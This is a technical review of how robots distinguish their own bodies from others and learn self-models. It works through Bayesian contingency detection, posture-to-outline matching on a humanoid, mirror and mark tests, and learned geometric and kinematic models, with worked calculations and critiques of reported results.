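Stoytchev's method gives a yes or no for each marker. Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, instead calculated the probability of each of three explanations for every object their robot saw. The robot, Nico, has a head, torso and arm with the proportions of a one-year-old child. In every frame, its software records whether the arm's motors are running and whether the object is moving, but it does not estimate a delay between the two.

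If the object is inanimate, it appears to move only through camera noise or because something dropped it. The chance of this is the same in every frame, whatever the motors are doing. If the object is the robot itself, the chance of motion depends on whether the motors are running. The likelihood of each explanation, meaning the probability of everything seen so far if that explanation is true, is a product over all the frames:

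likelihood of inanimate = product of P(noise) for each moving frame and 1 − P(noise) for each still frame

likelihood of self = product of P(what the camera saw | whether the motors were running)

If the object is another agent, the same chances apply, but the robot cannot read the other agent's motors and has to infer whether they are running. It does so frame by frame. First it works out how likely the agent is to be active now, given how likely it was to be active in the previous frame and how often agents start and stop:

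P(active now) = P(was active) × P(keeps going) + P(was resting) × P(starts)

The probability of what the camera saw is then an average over the two possibilities:

P(seen) = P(seen | active) × P(active now) + P(seen | resting) × P(resting now)

The robot multiplies these probabilities across frames and updates its belief about the agent's state after each frame. It has no separate data on how other agents move, so it uses its own values, including how often its motors start and stop. In effect, it treats another agent as a copy of itself whose motor readings are missing.

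Finally, the robot multiplies each likelihood by a prior, the probability it gives the explanation before seeing any evidence. Gold and Scassellati set the priors at 0.8 for inanimate and 0.1 for each of the other two. The robot then divides each product by the sum of all three products to get the posterior, or updated probability.

### Twenty trials with Nico

At the start of each trial, Gold and Scassellati let the robot Nico watch its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. Roughly every five seconds, the arm swept to a random position, taking about one second. Light fixtures and students passing in the hall were also in view. Nico initially set the probability that an object would move at 0.5, whether its motors were on or off. It improved these estimates by counting how often objects moved in each case, giving more weight to objects that were more likely to be itself.

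After four minutes, the chance of motion was about 0.73 with the motors running and 0.11 with them off, and the chance of noise was 0.02. The 0.73 figure is well below 1 partly because the arm often left the picture or the software lost track of it.

Gold and Scassellati then fixed these values and put a mirror in front of the robot, Nico. Afterwards Gold sat in front of Nico for two minutes, doing things that ranged from checking his watch to juggling. In all 20 trials, Nico classified its reflection as itself and Gold as another agent.

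That is a strong result for a method this simple, but 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The trials involved only one robot and one person, and Gold and Scassellati list no activity in which the person copied the robot. Stoytchev reports that a later version of the method could distinguish the robot from a person who tried to mimic it.

### A worked example

We can use the learned values to follow the calculation for the reflection. Nico's software makes about nine observations a second, so a one-second gesture every five seconds gives nine frames with the motors running and 36 with them off. Under the learned values, about seven of the nine frames and four of the 36 should show motion. Suppose the camera misses the motion in the first and last frames of each gesture, and the four stray frames are spread evenly over the rest period.

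For the first gesture, two of the likelihoods are easy to calculate:

self: 0.73⁷ × 0.27² = 0.0081

inanimate: 0.02⁷ × 0.98² = 0.0000000000012

For another agent, the robot needs its own rates of starting and stopping. It starts once in every 36 resting frames and stops once in every nine active ones. It also has to guess the agent's initial state, so it gives "active" and "resting" a probability of 0.5 each. Working through the nine frames gives a likelihood of 0.0025. Multiplying all three by their priors and dividing by the sum gives 77% for self and 23% for another agent. The same calculation can continue through later gestures:

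| Time | Self | Another agent | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Three frames into the first gesture | 67% | 31% | 1.5% |
| End of the first gesture (1 second) | 77% | 23% | about one in a billion |
| End of the second gesture (6 seconds) | 99.4% | 0.6% | negligible |
| End of the third gesture (11 seconds) | 99.99% | 0.01% | negligible |

The robot rules out "inanimate" within a fraction of a second. While the motors are running, a frame that shows movement has a probability of 0.73 if the object is the robot and 0.02 if it is inanimate, so each such frame favours "robot" over "inanimate" by 36.5 to one. Two of them easily outweigh a prior that favours "inanimate" by eight to one.

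Ruling out another agent takes longer, because an agent that has started to move will probably keep moving, as the robot's own arm does. Most of the evidence comes from the starts and stops, because the robot has a record of when its own motors start but can only estimate when another agent's do. After the first gesture, each five-second cycle multiplies the odds that the motion is the robot's own, rather than another agent's, by about 55. Nico's actual behaviour was similar. It judged its reflection to be itself after one complete movement and stayed confident.

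### Why the probabilities are too extreme

The one-in-a-billion figure is not credible, because multiplying the frames' probabilities together assumes that each frame is independent evidence, and successive frames are closely related. A dropped toy, for example, keeps falling for several frames. Gold and Scassellati include dropped objects in the inanimate explanation, yet their formula counts four frames of one fall as four independent events, with a combined probability of 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

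If the nine frames of a gesture carried no more information than one moving frame, the odds favoring "self" over "inanimate" would be 4.6 to one. Treating the frames as independent gives odds of about 800 million to one. The true odds lie between these figures and depend on how strongly the frames are related, which Gold and Scassellati did not measure. The ranking of the three explanations is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

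The same assumption makes the method sensitive to delay. The robot compares its motors with the image in the same frame. If the image lags, the arm appears still when the motors start and moving after they stop. Both mismatches are evidence against "self", and each extra frame of lag adds more.

Suppose the camera sees a perfect gesture, with motion in nine frames in a row and none in the next 36. With a lag of two frames, each cycle still favours self over another agent, but only by 1.8 to one. With a lag of three frames, or a third of a second, each cycle favours another agent by 12 to one. The robot would then make an own-as-outside error, assigning a higher probability with each cycle to its own arm belonging to someone else. This assumes that the lag appears after learning, for instance because of a slower network, since a lag present from the start would change the learned values and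 weaken the effect. Gold and Scassellati saw small, regular dips in Nico's confidence and attributed them to a slight lag of this kind.

### How to move, how long, and how strictly to judge

A builder using these methods has to choose how the robot moves. Stoytchev's commands were random in direction and size, but came at nearly regular intervals of about five seconds. A shop sign that lit up every five seconds could therefore produce a peak in the histogram. Varying the pauses at random would flatten that peak. But regular movement can also be useful. Fitzpatrick, Arsenio and Torres-Jara (2004) used the rhythm of repeated actions to work out which sights, sounds and joint readings belonged together.

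The tolerance is harder to choose. Stoytchev's 25% comes from studies of how well animals judge time, where the error grows in proportion to the interval. This gives an ample 250 milliseconds either way for an arm with a one-second delay, but only 25 milliseconds for a faster robot with a delay of a tenth of a second, which is less than the time between two frames of Stoytchev's camera. The tolerance for a fast robot should therefore depend on the measured spread of its delays and on its camera's frame rate.

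In *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, Gold and Scassellati (2005) based the window on measured delays. An earlier version of Nico recorded the delay between each command and the first visible movement of its arm, and kept the middle 95% of the values. The delays averaged about 600 milliseconds and covered a range of almost 400 milliseconds. Much of this variation came from the vision software, which detected motion mainly at the edges of the arm and could miss it against a dark background. A window that wide includes a lot of outside movement, and better motion detection would probably help more than a better rule for setting the limits.

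The robot does not need to babble for long. Nico's window changed little after about 20 measurements, or two minutes. Stoytchev's indices settled about five minutes into each 45-minute run. Stoytchev suggests calculating them over a moving window of recent data, which would also let the robot notice when its body or its delay had changed.

### Where timing gives the wrong answer

If a person moves at the same time as the robot, the robot can mistake the person's body for its own. Gold and Scassellati (2005) asked someone to shake her hand in front of Nico as soon as its arm moved. In 15 of 44 attempts, the robot labelled some part of the hand as its own. Gold and Scassellati call these conditions strenuous, but people often respond quickly to a robot's movements, for instance when they reach to take something from it. Stoytchev's robot arm would have the same trouble with anyone who moved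 within about a quarter of a second after it did.

One problem with these methods is that they record only whether something is moving. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) criticise the Bayesian method for reducing actions and images to on or off, and for needing a stable outline of the body. Their own robot also learned which way the image should move when its arm went left or right, and where its hand should appear. If a person moves at the right moment but in the wrong direction, the robot can therefore treat that movement as evidence against "self".

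Timing alone cannot exclude the arm's shadow or a cup in its gripper, because the arm makes both move at the right moment, just as a baby's wrist moves a toy tied to it. Stoytchev's robot was also right that it controlled the live picture on the television, but a robot that took the screen for part of its arm would plan its movements badly. Timing is therefore better evidence that a robot controls something (agency) than that the thing is part of its body (ownership).

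Touch can help a robot tell the objects it pushes from its own body. Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng (2016), in *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, gave a humanoid robot an artificial skin that sensed acceleration, force and nearby objects. The robot first found its arm by matching the skin's acceleration readings with movement in the image. It then looked for objects that moved while the arm was moving and touching them, and labelled these "usable". A shadow would not get this label because the skin would not register a touch. An object that stays in the gripper is harder to classify, and the right answer may depend on the task. Stoytchev sees an advantage in a robot being able to swap its gripper for another tool and quickly find out that it controls the new one.

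The opposite error happens when part of the body stays still. Suppose Nico could see its own torso while its arm moved. Each still frame with the motors running favours "inanimate" over "self" by 3.6 to one (0.98 ÷ 0.27), and nine in a row favour it by more than 100,000 to one. This did not happen in practice because Nico's vision software ignored anything that had not moved since the start of the experiment, so Nico could classify its arm but never its whole body. Stoytchev's method works better here because it keeps a separate index for each combination of joints. A marker has to respond to only one combination, and it keeps its label when the arm is at rest. But the method depends on coloured markers that the software can recognise again.

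A moving camera causes the reverse problem, because the whole scene moves on command when the robot turns its head. Gold and Scassellati (2005) suggest specifying in advance which motors move the camera, so the robot can ignore the motion they cause. *Contingency Perception and Agency Measure in Visuo-Motor Spiking Neural Networks* (Pitti, Mori and colleagues, 2009) describes a robot that was only a moving head with two cameras. The software attributed the main direction of motion in the image to the head's turning, and gave more weight to objects that moved differently. A network of simulated neurons then learned the timing by strengthening connections between neurons that regularly fired in close succession. The network learned to distinguish moving beings from other things, but it counted both the robot's own reflection and other people as moving beings.

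Even with a steady camera and a well-measured delay, timing works poorly when several bodies move at once in response to the same events. A robot can then use other information about itself in addition to when its motors started. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), for example, matches the posture a robot senses internally with the bodies it sees.

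## Picking out one's own body among others

A robot's joint sensors might register a raised left arm and bent knees, and usually only one body in view is in that pose. To recognize that body as its own, the robot has to predict what a given set of joint angles looks like from outside.

A robot with design drawings can calculate what its body looks like. A robot without them has a circular problem, because it must pick out its own body to learn what it looks like, and must know what it looks like to pick it out. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid this problem for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall with 29 joints.

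### Matching joint angles to an outline

A fixed camera about two metres in front of the robot films it together with one other body, either a person or an identical robot. For each frame, the software works through five steps:

1. An existing image model, SAM 3, cuts out the two bodies as plain outlines without naming them. The software centres and rescales each outline, so that its place and size in the picture don't matter.
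2. One neural network, the posture encoder, turns the 29 joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a short list of numbers.
3. A second network, the outline encoder, turns each outline into a list of the same length. The software then scores how well each outline's list agrees with the posture's list, with 1 as a perfect match.
4. The software gives each outline a weight that depends on its score, and blends the two lists into one summary of the frame. This weighting is called attention.
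5. During training, the software compares the posture with the summaries of 32 frames, one of which comes from the same moment. It adjusts both encoders so that this frame matches best.

In symbols, *p* is the list for the posture, *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the lists for the two outlines, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

score of outline k: s_k = p · o_k

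weight of outline k: w_k = exp(s_k ÷ 0.003) ÷ [exp(s₁ ÷ 0.003) + exp(s₂ ÷ 0.003)]

summary of the frame: f = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂

Because the divisor is small, a slight difference in score produces a large difference in weight. If the outlines score 0.80 and 0.79, the first gets 97% of the weight. With a divisor of 0.3 it would get 51%, and the summary would be an almost even mixture of both bodies.

The training penalty for frame i, known as a contrastive loss, is:

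loss = −ln [exp(p_i · f_i ÷ 0.01) ÷ sum over all 32 frames j of exp(p_i · f_j ÷ 0.01)]

If the posture matches all 32 frames equally well, the fraction is 1/32 and the loss is 3.47. If it matches its own frame at 0.80 and each of the others at 0.75, the fraction rises to 0.83 and the loss falls to 0.19.

Training doesn't require labels showing which outline is the robot. It requires only joint readings matched with pictures from the same moment, and the recording provides those matches. If the encoders at first give most of the weight to the person, training gradually moves it to the robot's outline, because the robot's shape changes with its joint angles and so helps to pick the right frame out of 32. The person's shape is unrelated to those angles.

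This argument holds only if the robot takes up varied postures, because otherwise many of the other 31 frames will match just as well. The other body must also move independently of the robot, since the outline of someone copying the robot would help to pick the right frame too.

### How often the robot chose correctly

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the method separately on 25,667 real frames of the robot with a person and 9,000 simulated frames of two identical robots. They also gave the pictures and joint angles to four vision-language models (VLMs), general-purpose AI models that take images and text. Random guessing would be right half the time.

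| Method | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Both outlines weighted equally | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

The result for identical robots is more informative because their outlines differ only in posture and heading. With a person in the image, the encoders could have learned to reject human shapes. Chen and colleagues respond that the joint readings match the robot's outline from the same moment much better than its outlines from other moments. This shows that the encoders are sensitive to posture, but it doesn't show how much of the 99.69% depends on posture.

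The paper describes the VLMs as performing at or only slightly above chance, but this is not true of LLaVA, which scored 77%. The low scores in the first column are also odd, because any model that can tell a robot from a person could answer correctly without reading the joint angles. The wording of the question may have contributed to these low scores. Newer models have since replaced both commercial ones.

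The method's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. It was 75% with lists of 8 numbers, 99.7% with 16, 93% with 32 and 99% with 64. This uneven pattern suggests that luck in training also affects accuracy. Raising the divisor in the weighting from 0.003 to 0.03 cut accuracy to 86%, and skipping the rescaling of outlines cut it to 90%.

The headline accuracy of 99.69% comes from the best of these settings on the validation frames. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so if Chen and colleagues chose the settings by their accuracy, they used labels for tuning, though not for training. They kept the training and validation frames separate, but don't say whether the two sets came from separate recordings. If they came from the same recordings, the test would be easier, because neighbouring video frames look nearly the same.

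### What wrong choices do to a body model

The robot then learns its three-dimensional shape from the outlines it has chosen. Another network uses the robot's posture and position to estimate whether a given point in space lies inside the robot's body. The software combines these estimates along each line of sight to predict the outline that should appear in the camera image. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and chosen outlines.

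If the robot chooses the wrong outline, it mistakes its own body for something outside it and the other body for its own. To measure the effect of such errors, Chen and colleagues replaced a random share of the correct outlines with those of the other body and retrained the model. They tested each version on 6,013 frames. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. Chamfer distance measures how far the predicted body is from the true one in three dimensions.

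| Share of correct outlines | Overlap with true outline | Average error per pixel | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 | 0.0055 | 0.066 |
| 90% | 0.867 | 0.0119 | 0.069 |
| 80% | 0.770 | 0.0266 | 0.097 |
| 70% | 0.716 | 0.0331 | 0.126 |
| 60% | 0.522 | 0.0445 | 0.452 |
| 50% | 0.107 | 0.0558 | 0.914 |

The outlines that the robot had chosen for itself gave an overlap of 0.902, the same as perfect ones.

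The scoring probably causes part of the collapse between 60% and 50%. A network that minimises squared error learns averages. If 70% of the outlines are correct, a pixel on the robot's chest counts as body in roughly 70% of the training frames, so the network learns a value near 0.7. The overlap score treats anything above 0.5 as body, so the chest still counts at 70% but is close to the threshold at 50%. The average error per pixel, which has no threshold, rises much more steadily.

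The same threshold can hide a problem at the top of the table, where corruption is mild. The overlap barely falls there, but false body volume (the paper calls it "ghost occupancy") already begins to appear around the other agent. As the share of wrong outlines grows, it gets stronger until the boundary between the two bodies breaks down. For a robot working next to people, this may be the more serious fault, because its model would count space occupied by a person as part of the robot's own body.

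Random mistakes are also a fairly easy test, since correct outlines of similar postures can outweigh them. A real robot would be more likely to repeat the same mistake, for instance whenever it stood with its arms at its sides like everyone else. Even if only 5% of all its choices were wrong, they could make up most of the examples for that posture, and the model would then learn the wrong body for it.

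### Using the model to reach

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the learned model was accurate enough to guide reaching. A person placed a small night-light on a table, and the robot adjusted the seven joint angles of its left arm until the model's estimate of the centre of its hand matched the light's position. They counted a trial as a success if the hand's centre came within 100 millimetres of the light, which was close enough to switch it on. The robot succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, with an average error of 51 millimetres.

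In a harder task, the light stood behind a board with a round hole 200 millimetres across. The robot searched for a sequence of arm positions and used its body model to reject any that would hit the board. It reached the light in 10 of 14 settings, so its true success rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 92%. The hand is 115 millimetres wide, which left about 42 millimetres of clearance on each side, less than the average miss in the first task.

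The robot could also copy a person's whole-body poses, with an average error of 36 millimetres across 50 poses. It needed outside support to stay upright, because the model represents the body's shape but not its weight or balance.

These results show that a robot can learn a usable body model without being told which body is its own, but not that it should learn one this way. Chen and colleagues did not compare the reaching results with those of a controller that uses the manufacturer's description of the arm, and a tolerance of 10 centimetres is loose for most manual tasks.

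### More bodies, moving cameras and imitators

The robot always had two outlines to choose from, and one was always its own. The method picks the better match and cannot reject both, so if the robot walked out of the picture and two people remained, it would identify one of them as the robot. Requiring a minimum score might prevent this, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

Research on people carrying motion sensors suggests how adding candidates affects matching. In *When We First Met*, Sun, Weng and Kitani (2020) matched five seconds of readings from a phone to one of several people in a video. Accuracy was 91% with two people, 84% with three, 67% with four and 82% with five. The group of five was easier than the group of four because its members' movements differed more, so the similarity of the candidates' movements can matter more than the number of candidates.

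Similar movements are a particular problem for the humanoid because it evaluates each frame separately. If two identical robots stand in the same pose and face the same way, their centred and rescaled outlines are almost the same, so the humanoid could not be trained to tell them apart reliably. The simulation rarely tested this case because Chen and colleagues divided the simulated robots into two pools and paired them at random, so the second robot never imitated the first. Real robots of the same model, however, often start from the same standing pose and carry out the same task.

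Watching for longer would help if the robots' movements eventually diverged. *MoBind* (Nguyen, Chin and Hoai, 2026) trained a similar contrastive method on five-second stretches of movement instead of single frames. In scenes with several people, the method identified the person wearing a set of sensors 98% of the time. Lining up the sensor readings with the video in time was harder for repetitive exercises. On one set of rehabilitation exercises, accuracy rose from 88% with 20-second clips to 100% with three-minute clips.

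A robot could also make its movements less predictable. In *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a simulated agent choose its commands at random, including the command to do nothing. For each object, the software compared the average change after a command with the average change after doing nothing. It then shuffled the record of commands many times to see how often chance produced an equally large difference. On a simulated robot arm, this method found 98% of the true body parts, but only 26% of the things it labelled as body were correct. A stricter threshold raised the share of correct labels to 65%. Like the timing methods, this method would still mistake someone who quickly copied each movement for part of the robot's body.

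Position can also help tell apart robots that look alike. In *Real-Time Visual Tracking and Identification for a Team of Homogeneous Humanoid Robots* (2018), each robot broadcasts the direction it is facing, and the software matches these headings to the robots in the camera image. When the headings are too similar, the software relies more on where the robots are standing. The G1 also estimates its own position, but Chen and colleagues left this estimate out of the matching so that identity would not depend on where the robot stood. The estimate may be the only useful clue when two identical robots are in the same pose.

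The outlines depend on SAM 3, which marks where each body ends. Chen and colleagues say that it was reliable in their experiments but that its mistakes would carry over into every later step. If the robot picked up a box, for example, SAM 3 might include the box in the robot's outline, and the body model would learn the box as part of the robot.

In the earlier *Enabling the Sense of Self in a Dual-Arm Robot*, AlQallaf and Aragon-Camarasa (2020) trained a network on joint readings and full-colour pictures that they had labelled according to whether the robot's arms were in view. The network was right 89% of the time in scenes it had not seen before, but it tended to focus on bright colours. In one cluttered scene, it mistook a yellow pot for part of the robot. The newer method cannot make that particular mistake because it uses plain outlines, which remove colour and background.

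The fixed camera is perhaps the largest practical limitation. Most robots carry their cameras on their bodies, so they can see their arms but rarely their whole outline. A camera on the wall could show the whole outline, but the match between posture and outline depends on the viewing angle, so the robot would probably have to relearn it for each new camera position. A mirror lets a robot see itself from outside with its own camera.

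### Recognising a reflection by prediction error

Lanillos and colleagues used a mirror in 2020, with a wheeled robot called TIAGo that has one arm and a camera in its head. It waved its hand left and right, with random pauses. For up to 20 seconds, a network learned to predict where the moving hand would appear in the image from the angles of the arm's seven joints. The robot then kept waving and compared each prediction with what the camera saw. At every step, the software added a new piece of evidence to a running total:

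new evidence = −½ × (squared error ÷ expected variance) − penalty for an uncertain prediction + ln P(the image moved the right way for the command)

The probability of "self" rises when errors are small and drops sharply when an error is large. Dividing the error by the expected variance keeps the robot from rejecting its own hand because of ordinary camera noise.

Lanillos and colleagues ran ten trials at each of ten positions in front of the mirror, and the robot recognised itself in all 100. When it faced a similar robot that made the same movements with different pauses, it found no stable relation to learn and correctly decided that the other robot was not itself. It also rejected a person who tried to copy it, because small delays and differences produced errors. But they acknowledge that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised body for its own.

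The system could follow only one moving shape, so it never had to choose between bodies. But it could decide that the shape in front of it was not its own body, which the G1 could not do. It also needed time to wave and learn, whereas the G1, once trained, could choose from a single frame, even while standing still.

Perception and control can interfere with each other. TIAGo's controller moved the arm in ways that reduced prediction error. When another hand was in view, the robot sometimes used visual input from that hand to estimate the position of its own arm. The estimate shifted towards the other hand, and for a while the robot mirrored that hand's movements.

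In *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)*, three identical robots moved at random in front of a mirror at the same time, and each one found its own reflection. *BrainCog* (2022) explains that each robot had learned how the angle of its arm related to the angle it saw, and picked the reflection closest to its prediction. The experiment used three real lookalikes, eight years before the G1 study used two, but these robots also moved independently of one another.

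### Recognising a face

In the mirror test that psychologists use, an experimenter secretly puts a mark on the face of a child or chimpanzee and watches whether the subject touches the mark after looking in a mirror. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) built an appearance-based version of the test for Nao, a small humanoid robot.

Researchers trained a network on 800 pictures of the robot's reflection to predict what its face should look like when its head was turned to a given angle. The software subtracted this prediction from the camera image, which made a coloured sticky note stand out as a large error. The eyes and the edges of the face also produced large errors because they are hard to predict, so the software scaled each pixel's error by how much that pixel normally varied. Without this correction, it flagged many parts of the face and could not isolate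 the mark. The robot then reached for the mark using arm positions the researchers had taught it by moving its arm by hand.

Two Nao robots with very different faces passed the test, after the team retrained the system for the second one. But the system assumes that the face in the mirror belongs to the robot. If the robot saw another Nao of the same design with a note on its forehead, it would probably reach for its own forehead. The system detects changes in a familiar appearance, which is useful for noticing dirt or damage, but another method is needed to determine whose body it is.

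*MirrorBench* (2026), a set of mirror tests for AI models that handle images and text, points out that robot versions of the test usually simplify it or give the robot a lot of prior knowledge. Nao, for example, was given the knowledge of which body was its own, while TIAGo and the G1 had to work that out. Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot first use movement to identify its own body. It could then learn its appearance from images it had already identified as its own, much as the G1 learned its shape from the outlines it had chosen.

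## Learning the body's shape and movement, and relearning them after damage

Once a robot has picked out its own body, it can learn a self-model, an internal representation of the body's shape, movement or dynamics. Engineers write most robots' self-models from design drawings. A learned self-model can also cover bodies that are hard to describe with equations, and the robot can correct it when a part bends or wears out. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that the body model in a robot's controller may become inaccurate, and reviews research in which robots keep inferring the model from their own sensor data.

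Self-models differ in what they contain:

| Content | What it describes | What the robot can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Which points in space the body fills in a given posture | Avoid obstacles and judge whether it fits through a gap |
| Kinematics | How each joint moves the parts beyond it | Find the joint angles that bring its hand to a target |
| Dynamics | How motor effort, weight and outside forces produce motion | Keep its balance and predict the torque at each joint |

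Geometry and kinematics are enough for slow reaching but not for balance.

Hoffmann and colleagues note that the human body schema covers both properties that change from moment to moment, such as a limb's position, and those that change slowly, such as its size. Most robots can read their joint angles directly from sensors, but they have to learn the slowly changing properties, and damage can alter these without any sensor detecting it.

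### Fifteen guesses about one body

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its trunk. At first it had no information about how its limbs were connected. It learned in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its trunk tilts.
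2. The software searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
3. The software tries out possible movements on all 15 bodies and picks the one for which their predictions differ most.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the software returns to the second step with the new data.

Suppose three of the simulated bodies predict tilts of 5, 5 and 6 degrees for one movement, and 2, 9 and 20 degrees for another. Measuring the tilt after the first movement would leave all three plausible, while measuring it after the second would rule out at least one and probably two. Over 30 experiments with 16 movements each, choosing movements for which the predictions differed widely found the correct arrangement of limbs more often than choosing movements at random, with about the same amount of computing.

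A robot can use disagreement among its candidate models as a rough sign of error, since it can't compare its self-model with its actual body. In the 30 experiments, error tended to be larger when the models disagreed more (a rank correlation of 0.425). This correlation is only moderate, and all 15 models can make the same mistake, especially if the software can't simulate the correct body.

Bongard and colleagues then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed the cycle, found that a leg had become shorter, and devised a new gait that kept it moving forward. At this stage, the software could change the sizes of the limbs in its self-model but not their arrangement, so it could detect a shortened leg but not an extra limb. The robot also traveled different distances than the self-model predicted, most likely because friction is hard to simulate.

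In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson replaced the simulated bodies with a neural network. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), Columbia University's own account of the work, reports that an arm with four joints first moved along about 1,000 random paths. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions were accurate to about four centimetres. The arm then picked up objects and dropped them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone, so success with feedback is weak evidence that a self-model is accurate.

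### Learning the whole shape from cameras

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a network to predict how far any point in space is from the surface of a robot's body, given the robot's joint angles. This distance is zero on the surface, so the robot can reconstruct its whole shape in any posture by testing many points. It can then check whether its elbow will hit a shelf, which it couldn't do with a model that predicts only the position of its hand. It can also search for joint angles that put part of its body on a target.

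Five depth cameras, which measure distance as well as colour, recorded a real arm in 7,888 random postures, taking about eight seconds for each and more than 17 hours in total. The learned shape was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In a simulated test with 100 targets behind an obstacle, the planner found 95 paths that the self-model predicted to be free of collisions, and 92 of these were in fact collision-free. When predicting the hand's position, a network that reused what it had learned about the whole shape had an error of about 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 centimetres for one trained from scratch.

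Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced the five depth cameras to one ordinary camera. Their arm had four joints and stood a metre away from the camera, against a plain background. The camera took 12,000 small pictures as the arm worked through its range of postures, and the software turned each one into a black-and-white outline by colour. For every pixel, the network considers 64 points along the line of sight and estimates how solid and how visible each one is:

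predicted pixel = sum over the 64 points of (solidity × visibility)

The network learns from the mismatch between predicted and actual outlines, as the body model of the humanoid G1 did. A single camera shows only one side of the arm at a time, but turning the arm in front of a fixed camera gives the same views as moving a camera around a still arm. Hu and colleagues used this to recover three-dimensional shape from flat pictures. Because most pixels show background, the network sometimes got stuck predicting an empty picture. When this happened, they restarted training. They also trained the network mainly on the middle of the picture at first.

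The arm used the finished model to follow a spiral and to reach around obstacles. Hu and colleagues had programmed in how the first two joints rotate and where the camera stood, so the arm started with slightly more knowledge than the title suggests. The network had to learn the rest, including the arm's shape and the effect of the other two joints.

The colour-based method depends heavily on a plain background. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) tested it with leaves, pigeons and an ordinary laboratory in the background. The outlines it produced overlapped with the true ones by only 0.15 to 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. In one scene, the software counted part of a roof as part of the robot, which is an outside-as-own error. A network trained to label each pixel as robot or background raised the overlap to between 0.67 and 0.71, but Rezvani and colleagues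 trained it on images already labelled with the correct outlines.

They also blurred the pictures or added random noise, which made the self-model's error three to five times larger. Cleaning the pictures brought the error back to about 0.006, close to its original level. Simply reusing the training picture with the most similar joint angles gives an error of 0.010, so a threefold increase would make the self-model worse than this shortcut. For cluttered backgrounds, Rezvani and colleagues report the quality of the outlines but not of the resulting self-model. Such backgrounds would probably make the self-model much worse, since the G1's body model failed when enough of its training outlines showed the wrong body.

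### Predicting how every point moves

These methods all rely on joint sensors, which soft robots often lack. An inflatable finger bends along its whole length, so no small set of joint angles describes its posture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, avoid this problem by inferring the robot's shape from the current camera image. For each point on the body, their network also estimates how far and in which direction the point would move if a command changed slightly:

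movement of a point = J × change in the commands

J is the Jacobian, a table with one column for each command. Suppose a one-unit increase would move a fingertip 40 millimetres to the right for the first command and 5 millimetres for the second. Raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2 then moves the fingertip 4 − 1 = 3 millimetres to the right. A Jacobian field gives such a table for every point in space.

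To train the network, Li and colleagues filmed each robot for two to three hours with 12 depth cameras while it carried out random commands. The network receives an image from one camera and predicts the motion that another camera records. No one labels which motor moves which part. Once trained, the network needs only one camera. About 12 times a second, the software searches for the commands that would best produce the desired motion.

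The method worked on four very different machines. A rigid hand with 16 joints reached its target postures with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint, and a cheap arm with loose gears came within 6 millimetres on average. On a soft, wrist-like platform, Li and colleagues glued on a rod carrying 350 grams of weights, which made the platform visibly tilt. The platform still completed its movement without retraining, with an error of 7.3 millimetres.

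The platform could cope with the weights because the software kept checking the image and correcting the motion, without needing to determine whether the body had changed or something was pulling on it. That is an advantage for control, but the robot could not give a repair technician a diagnosis. The method also assumes slow movement, and the camera must capture everything that affects the motion. A camera may not show whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground, for example, and the same command has different effects depending on whether it is. Li and colleagues suggest adding touch sensors for this.

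### When a good picture hides wrong joints

It is tempting to judge a visual self-model by how well its predicted pictures match the real ones. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, show why this can go wrong. Their self-model keeps appearance and kinematics apart. It represents the robot's appearance with many small coloured blobs, each attached to one rigid part, and describes every rotating joint by the line in space around which it turns. To find the position of a part, the software combines the turns of all the joints between the base and that part:

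pose of the third part = turn about axis 1 × turn about axis 2 × turn about axis 3

To learn which blobs belong to which part, the robot moves one joint at a time, so that only the parts beyond that joint move. The joint axes are measured separately, using an external camera that tracks a marker on the robot's hand. When only one joint turns, the whole hand rotates around that joint's axis, so the software can calculate the axis without knowing exactly how the marker is mounted.

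Chen and Tan tested this on a real robot arm with six joints. They compared it with the manufacturer's description of the arm, after using the same marker measurements to adjust for the positions of the arm and the marker.

| Test on the real arm | Learned self-model | Manufacturer's description |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in predicting the hand's position (15 postures) | 6.4 mm | 11.7 mm |
| Targets for which the software found a usable solution | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
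| Median miss when reaching without feedback (12 shared targets) | 6.0 mm | 4.8 mm |

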